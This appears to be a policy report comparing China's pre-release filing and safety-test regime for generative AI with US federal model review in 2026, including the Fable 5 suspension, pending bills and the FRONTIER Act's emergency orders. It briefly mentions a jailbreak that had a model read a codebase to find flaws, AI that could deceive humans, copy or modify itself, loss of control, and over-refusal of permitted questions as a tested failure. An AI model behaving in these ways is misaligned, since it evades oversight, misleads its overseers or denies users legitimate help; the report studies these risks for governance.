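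The phrase comes from China's controls on online speech. Since March 2022, services whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file those algorithms and undergo security assessments, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun. Rules on synthetic media added similar duties in January 2023. The regime for generative AI extends this approach, so it focuses mainly on what the public will read and see.

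This helps to explain why the Measures exclude research and internal use, since a model that only a company's own staff use can hardly sway public opinion. The government also wanted to encourage development. Han Kun (2023) found the final Measures more tolerant of immature services than the draft of April 2023. But the exclusion leaves out dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model's weights. The boundary of the exclusion is also unclear. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) points out that the Measures do not define use by the public, and predicts that officials will decide case by case.

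### How a company obtains a number

There are two procedures. A company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own copy of a model needs a full filing. A company whose app simply calls a model that someone else has already filed needs only to register the app with the local internet regulator. A full filing has four main steps:

1. The company tests its training data, its model and its safeguards, or hires an outside agency to do so, and writes an assessment report.
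2. It applies to the regulator's provincial office, which passes the application up to the CAC, according to the Guangzhou industry bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies.
3. If the CAC accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.
4. The company displays the model's name and number in its product.

The assessment and the model filing come before launch. The algorithm filing is a separate requirement, due within ten working days after the service starts.

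The displayed number also makes the rule easier to enforce, because an app store can check for it. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reports that Huawei added such a check to its store in 2026. Xie and Zhao's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) describes how, in July 2023, before the Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

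### What the applicant must show

The technical criteria first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has applied since November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that must pass the tests helped write them.

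Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography,
- nine kinds of discrimination,
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets,
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or endangering their health,
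- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information.

The company must check each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and reject any source where more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first four groups. It then filters the remaining data.

To test the model, it builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, contain questions the model should refuse and questions it should not. The company should update all three banks at least once a month. Assessors then draw random samples:

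| Test | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
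| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Under the last test, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. If assessors ask 300 of them, the model may refuse no more than 15. The model therefore has to discuss politics in a way that passes the other tests.

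The pass rate for answers to risky questions applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't meet it just by adding a filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user.

But the pass rate is an average over all 31 risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 about one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5%, well above the required 90%. Even without this problem, a 90% pass rate would provide almost no information about rare failures.

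The figures are also less binding than they look. The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, and most of the numbers are in an appendix "for reference". Only one of the pass rates in the table, the 90% figure, also appears in the main text. The 2024 version let a company use different safeguards if it could prove they were equally effective, much as the FAA can accept an equivalent level of safety for an unusual aircraft. But officials use these documents to judge filings, so a company would presumably be unwise to ignore the numbers.

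### Registrations, delays and penalties

The number of filings has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for 2026 from the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month. These figures count services and apps, and do not show how many models or companies exist, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

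The Measures set no deadline for the model filing, and it is hard to establish how long one takes in practice. The rules for the separate algorithm filing give officials 30 working days to process a complete filing. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's first attempt had failed for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months.

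The CAC's notices list the number of completed filings but omit rejected and abandoned ones. Nobody outside the government can therefore calculate a refusal rate or tell whether the CAC mainly rejects unsafe models or asks applicants to revise their answers.

Known penalties for skipping the assessment are mild. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of enforcement cases published in September, includes two examples. A company in Sichuan offered chat and image generation inside another app without the required assessment or AI labels, and regulators took the service offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed questions to several large models. The regulator warned the company, ordered it to correct the problem and disciplined the people responsible. The Measures provide for warnings, public criticism and correction orders, then suspension in serious cases. Other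 laws can add fines.

In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, regulators took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. The campaign targeted unfiled models, but also missing labels, weak content filters and poisoned training data, so the total does not show how many companies had evaded the filing requirement.

### Open-weight models

The Measures regulate services to the public and do not expressly mention publishing a model's weights, so a developer that only uploads weights, without running a service, may fall outside them. Officials could interpret the rules more broadly. Whoever uses a copy of the model to serve the public must file. According to Sabio, in practice this includes a company that fine-tunes an open model or runs it on its own servers, even if the original developer has already filed for its own chatbot.

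This differs from California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have made the original developer responsible for most modified copies. The Chinese arrangement puts the duty on a company that regulators can find and shut down. It does little about someone who downloads the weights, removes the safeguards and uses the model privately, or about users abroad. It may also be hard to apply, because a company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data.

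TC260's 2024 document required companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that had completed a filing. The 2025 standard drops this clause but adds rules for models that run on a user's device. Such a model needs a built-in module that screens its output against a keyword list, keeps safety logs, and downloads updates whenever the device is online.

### Political content and catastrophic risk

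The tests concentrate on speech. The 17 risks in the first two groups account for at least 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks. No category specifically covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A tester could include such questions under terrorism or under content that other laws prohibit, but does not have to. The tests check whether an answer is acceptable, not how much the model would help a capable attacker. A model that refuses a crude question about a pathogen may still give expert help to someone who breaks the request into smaller steps.

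The 2024 document did mention more extreme dangers. It told companies to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass rate for these dangers, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

Chinese institutions have given these risks more attention in other documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed a risk framework for developers with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Both frameworks are voluntary, and neither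 makes a filing depend on the result.

Official measures have moved more slowly. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that added an article on AI, which covers monitoring and assessing risks. It also reports an August 2025 draft that would require expert ethics review of some research, such as work on highly autonomous decision systems, including projects the 2023 Measures exclude. Guidance on emergencies, also from 2025, still emphasizes content. It lists serious violations of socialist core values, along with large data leaks, as incidents that companies may have to report immediately.

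In 2026 regulators paid some attention to cyber misuse, praising the company MiniMax in their account of the spring campaign for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree, notes that China's planning agency called in July for faster work on a general AI law, which could give tests for severe risks a firmer legal basis.

### What a gate at this scale can and cannot do

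Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement among commentators over whether China's regulators are putting "AI in chains" or giving it a "helping hand". Requiring companies to complete an assessment and filing before public release has not stopped the industry from growing quickly. Chinese companies have released models close to the international frontier, and The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* reports more than 700 million users by June 2026.

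That does not show that the requirement is a small burden. Nobody has published how many products it delayed or discouraged, and developers can keep working on a model while they wait, because research needs no filing. The assessment is also far easier to run than a drug trial. The company asks its model a few thousand questions and counts the acceptable answers. Good tests for catastrophic risks would need scarce experts and much more time, so the CAC's pace of 50 filings a month does not show how quickly a regulator could review frontier models for those risks. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts how far China can enforce the stricter existing requirements, because Chinese companies replace their models so quickly.

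The CAC also has broad discretion. The Measures specify no grounds for refusing a filing and no procedure for appealing against a refusal. China's Administrative Licensing Law entitles applicants for a licence to a decision by a deadline, written reasons for a refusal, and notice of their right to appeal. The CAC treats its procedure as a filing, not a licence, so a company may struggle to claim those protections. It could still sue under general administrative law, but it would be challenging the regulator whose cooperation it needs for its next product, in courts that are not independent of the Communist Party. Officials can therefore respond quickly to a danger the rules don't cover, but they can also block a harmless model because they dislike its political output.

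## US federal review of models before release

Unlike China, the US has no federal law that requires companies to submit an AI model to a government agency before releasing it. In June 2026 the Trump administration invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Ten days later it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that were already in use. Two bills in Congress would make federal review mandatory.

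### The executive order of 2 June

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things:

- a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which of them are "covered frontier models", a decision that belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency,
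- a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help to choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early.

The threshold depends on what a model can do, not on the computing power used to train it, so it could cover a small but dangerous model. But because the tests are classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

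Government access can last up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, and developers do not have to fix problems the agencies find. It also specifies that this part does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

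Some people wanted the government to go further. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that in May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed denying government contracts to large developers whose models failed a security review. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, welcomed the order as a first step but complained in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

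### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had released Fable to general users with safeguards, and Mythos to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

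The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had watched a demonstration that found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because nobody can yet make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

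Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government gave the public little evidence to judge its claims by. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this. He told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

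In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Other developers cannot learn from his statement what they would have to do to avoid a similar order.

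### The legal basis

Export-control law governs what American companies may send abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Lawfare explains that the letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export-control law to restrict the mere use of a model unprecedented.

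Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found several weaknesses in it. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not identify any such use. The other provision lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits better, but it leaves open whether using a model counts as an export.

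Commerce's argument depends on the concept of a deemed export, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The export-control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

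Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on a very large number of its answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. According to the essay, this is probably not enough, because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs even though programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. Commerce has a stronger case over foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

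Legal commentators disagreed about how serious these problems were. The essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", while the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the order had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, arguing in part that access to a model is not a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

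Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor way to keep a dangerous model off the market, because it restricts users by nationality rather than by what they might do. If Anthropic could have checked every user's nationality, it could have kept selling Fable to any American, including one who wanted to attack a power grid.

### Was this licensing without a statute?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both concluded that the federal review amounts to licensing. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise".

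On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could release the model broadly.

The administration says the June order remains voluntary, and it is in the sense that the order does not require developers to ask before releasing a model. But Kessler warned the House committee that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the order's process, S&P Global reports. After that warning, a developer could hardly treat the process as optional.

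The Center for American Progress also suggests that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but that does not fit Anthropic's case well. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others. The order was also only ten days old, so the agencies had not yet designed the voluntary framework. A developer could therefore cooperate with the government and still lose access to its market.

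Drug companies know broadly what evidence the FDA wants and can contest a refusal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back. The Cato Institute, which opposes drug-style approval for AI, therefore considers the informal system in some ways worse than formal licensing. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could give a political ally early access to a model, or hold back a model from a company he disliked.

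Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system, but sensible developers would take them into account. Some critics do not object to the government having power over releases. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

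### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the size of the company. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but only a new act of Congress could bring it into force.

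The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require every covered developer to participate. On request, the developer would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a covered system without meeting these duties would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment.

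The department's testers would attack the model as skilled criminals or spies might, and estimate how likely it was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of control over a system, its use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, deception by the system, and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or "healthy labor markets". A laboratory test might show whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it could measure very little of the model's effect on the labour market.

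The developer would receive a report identifying the risks. But the bill does not define an acceptable result or let the secretary refuse permission, so a developer that had cooperated fully could legally release a model that tested badly. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the government stop a model it found dangerous enough.

The ban also has gaps in its timing. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the bill does not delay the ban until then, so for up to three months developers might have to participate in a programme that did not yet exist. The bill sets no deadline for a test either. Read literally, it would let a developer that had enrolled and supplied everything requested release its model before the testers had finished. The secretary could argue that participation includes waiting for the results, and with a fine of at least $1 million a day, a cautious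 company would probably wait.

These omissions partly reflect the bill's stated purpose, which is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards and licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It makes sense to collect evidence before setting a pass mark, but doing so is risky if it gives one department the weights of every leading model, and the bill has no specific rules for protecting them.

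### The Gottheimer–Lawler bill: 30 days for the NSA

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act in September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill is closer to approval regulation. The Commerce Department would write rules for "covered foundation models", and developers would have to give the NSA access to each such model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this as full access.

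According to MeriTalk, developers would also have to tell the NSA about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. Developers would then generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

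The NSA's recommendations would therefore bind developers, unlike the Energy Department's report. If the NSA recommended a filter on certain cyber questions, the developer would normally have to install it before release. If the NSA could also recommend against releasing a model at all, the bill would give it something close to a veto.

| | June 2026 order | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Gottheimer–Lawler bill |
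|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above a classified level of cyber capability | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Foundation models covered by Commerce Department rules |
| Evidence | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Participation in testing, plus code, data and weights on request | Access to the model, plus information on training, safety tests and deployment plans |
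| Standard for release | None | Cooperation with the programme | Generally, carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, once it has cooperated | The NSA, in effect, if it finishes in time |
| If the review is late | The developer may proceed | No deadline or default | The developer may proceed |

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill covers fewer dangers than its older counterpart, and specialists can test for those dangers more directly. It lets regulators decide which models it applies to, so they could respond faster than Congress if smaller models became dangerous. But they could also narrow the rules until they applied to hardly any models. The NSA would also need criteria for its recommendations, because without them it could make quite different demands of two developers with similar models.

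### Who would carry out the reviews

Kessler told Congress that, within the Commerce Department, the AI testing centre is responsible for assessing frontier models. The centre was created under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

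The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The FDA's fees for three full drug applications would exceed the centre's annual budget. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. As of November, the head of the centre's parent institute was also running the centre.

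The centre has also stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement might bring the centre more money and attention, but it could also make it easier for politicians to influence its findings.

Congress has not formally authorised the centre. A June draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised it, with $100 million a year for three years (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Later that month Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would establish an AI evaluation centre by statute. Even if such a bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money each year.

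Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that even with $100 million a year in funding, federal review would be limited mainly by staff, not computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that rules that speed up hiring would not close the gap between government and industry pay. Most people with the right experience have worked at the companies they would review, so the government would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

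Neither compulsory bill gives the main job to the centre. The Energy Department and the NSA are much larger, and both are used to handling secrets. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. But the NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, so it would probably need help from other agencies to judge whether a model could assist with a biological weapon. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it would have its own uses for the capabilities it was assessing.

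### What happens when a review is late

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill, like the 1938 drug law, allows a product to go on sale if the government misses its deadline. OpenAI proposed the same rule on 2 June in a blueprint for federal legislation. Khan's June markup critiques that blueprint clause by clause, not the executive order or the Obernolte–Trahan draft that appeared in the same week.

OpenAI's blueprint would require the Commerce Department's centre to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If it lacked the staff or equipment to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the centre was most overloaded. The blueprint would also make developers disclose the centre's findings and keep them liable for severe harm, but Khan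 notes that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

Suppose the NSA has two teams, each team needs 30 days to review a model, and six developers submit models on the same day. Each team can finish two reviews before the extended deadline, so two of the six models go on sale without a completed review. With a third team, the agency could review all six. The protection the statute provides would therefore depend on the agency's budget.

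Such bunching is likely because AI companies often hurry to answer a rival's release, and substantial modifications would add to the queue. Developers would have no financial reason to want a well-staffed reviewer. A developer might gain by answering the agency's questions slowly, unless the review clock paused until the developer supplied the missing information.

A serious argument for deemed approval is that it prevents officials from blocking a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. Anthropic's experience in June gives developers reason to fear this, especially those that have quarrelled with the administration. A deadline also makes the agency concentrate on the most important risks.

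The opposite default would keep a model off the market until the review was complete. Suppose a 60-day delay costs $500 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. By Learned Hand's reasoning, the delay is worthwhile only if finishing the review prevents more than $500 million of expected harm. The review would have to cut the probability of a $50 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. Some of the lost benefits would be improvements in safety, because a model that can find software flaws for attackers can also help developers find and repair them.

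On these figures, one delay costs five times as much as the $100 million a year proposed for the testing centre. Hiring enough reviewers, if they can be found, would be much cheaper than accepting either long delays or unreviewed releases. The stricter default would also give developers a reason to support that spending, and perhaps to pay for it through fees, as drug companies do. But if Congress or a president cut the agency's staff anyway, new models could be held up for months even though no one had found them dangerous.

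Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would help with a temporary backlog, but the law would still need a rule for what happens when the extension runs out. A statute could also allow a limited release during the review, much as OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Security teams could then use the model to repair software while the developer waited for permission to sell it to everyone else.

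## Emergency orders to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could stop the model on a finding of extreme danger. The compulsory NSA review would instead come before release. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. Several rival proposals would give the government a similar power to stop models on different terms, but most have no public text.

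### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers by size. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with Commerce |
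| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The dollar figures cover the previous three years, and a company must meet both. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework.

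The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which neither California nor New York does. FAI, a technology think tank, points out that a large developer's auditor would check only whether the company followed its framework. A very large developer's evaluator would also judge whether the company's safety practices were good enough.

### Licensed evaluators

To get a licence, an evaluator must show Commerce its test methods and prove it is independent of the AI industry. Commerce must revoke the licence if models the evaluator has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had found the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict. But each developer picks its own evaluator, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the evaluator only for wilful misconduct.

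The evaluator must report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the evaluator has another seven to say whether the response is adequate. If the evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

These assessments are not tied to a model's release, so a developer could launch a model a week after one report and wait almost six months for the next, although Commerce may demand an extra assessment at any time. The requirement begins up to a year after Commerce licenses the first evaluator with room for a client, so it would never begin if no suitable organisation applied. In her critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one by a new private industry,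 since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Evaluators must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the bill's term for its test of benefits against risk.

Suppose a model would bring $40 billion of benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes the FRONTIER Act's standard, which compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose also that a $100 million filter would halve the risk. The bill does not require the filter, because the model passes without it. Learned Hand's formula, which applies to each precaution separately, does require it, because the filter prevents $5 billion of expected harm.

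The bill doesn't explain how to estimate the benefits. Much of the information would presumably come from the developer, which has an incentive to be optimistic.

A model that fails the standard may still go on sale. Very large developers face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an evaluator, withholding records or failing to report, but not for ignoring the evaluator's recommendations. Commerce needs an emergency order to stop a model on the grounds that it is dangerous.

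### What an emergency order can do

Section 8 of the bill allows the Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers frontier developers of every size. But it does not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than the bill's threshold, which Commerce may raise but not lower.

An order can bar only particular users or uses, or apply only until the developer has installed a specified safeguard. In June, Commerce cut off Fable's users by nationality. Under this bill, if it had found a danger on the required scale, it could instead have restricted, for example, only the use of the model to search other people's software for flaws.

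The order must describe the danger, any correction that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the order. Before making a final finding, Commerce must normally apply any relevant test methods it has published. Final orders are public, apart from sensitive details, so other developers can learn what to avoid.

### From a provisional order to a final one

Commerce begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of imminent risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but Commerce can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The longest version of the timetable runs as follows:

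| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for Commerce to decide, if the request arrived on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless Commerce renews it |

The process is shorter if the developer requests a hearing quickly. If it asks on day 0, Commerce must decide by day 30, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. If the developer never asks, Commerce can issue a final order after the ten days.

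A final order lasts 90 days. Commerce can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and Commerce must answer within 14 days.

The deadlines are strict for the government. Commerce can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force and, if the developer has requested a hearing, only after deciding the case. It may not issue a second provisional order on materially the same facts. If Commerce missed the day-45 deadline, it would therefore lose its power to stop the model on the evidence it had. This resembles deemed approval, although materially new facts would let Commerce start again.

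### Evidence and court review

At the hearing, Commerce must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen, so Commerce could be judging its own order.

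No court may review a provisional order until a final order exists, except on constitutional grounds. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse, a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales without any court deciding whether the evidence justified the order. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, well within that limit. Still, delaying court review makes sense in a real emergency, because a court could otherwise lift the order before anyone had examined the danger.

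Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the court disagrees about the risk.

### Copies, penalties and the exclusive route

An order also covers modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned or compressed ones, unless it provides otherwise. It also covers later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this rule, a developer could use the restricted model to train a nearly identical successor and release that instead.

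But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded open weights, or an unconnected rival that had trained its own model on the stopped model's outputs.

The fine for breaking an order can reach $10 million a day, which is about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Individuals who wilfully break an order, or direct someone else to, face up to ten years in prison. The prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

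The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency could no longer use export controls for this purpose. But the clause, read literally, covers only that kind of risk, so an official who called a danger serious but not catastrophic could argue that the older powers still applied. The government might then be able to restrict a model more easily over a lesser danger than over a catastrophic one.

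### Rival proposals and their sponsors

| Proposal | Ground for stopping a model | Who decides | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce, with court review of final orders | Full bill |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Model judged unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | None; press reports only |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Imminent risk from a short list of causes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | None; press and law-firm reports only |
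| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not stated in the sponsors' release | Outline only |

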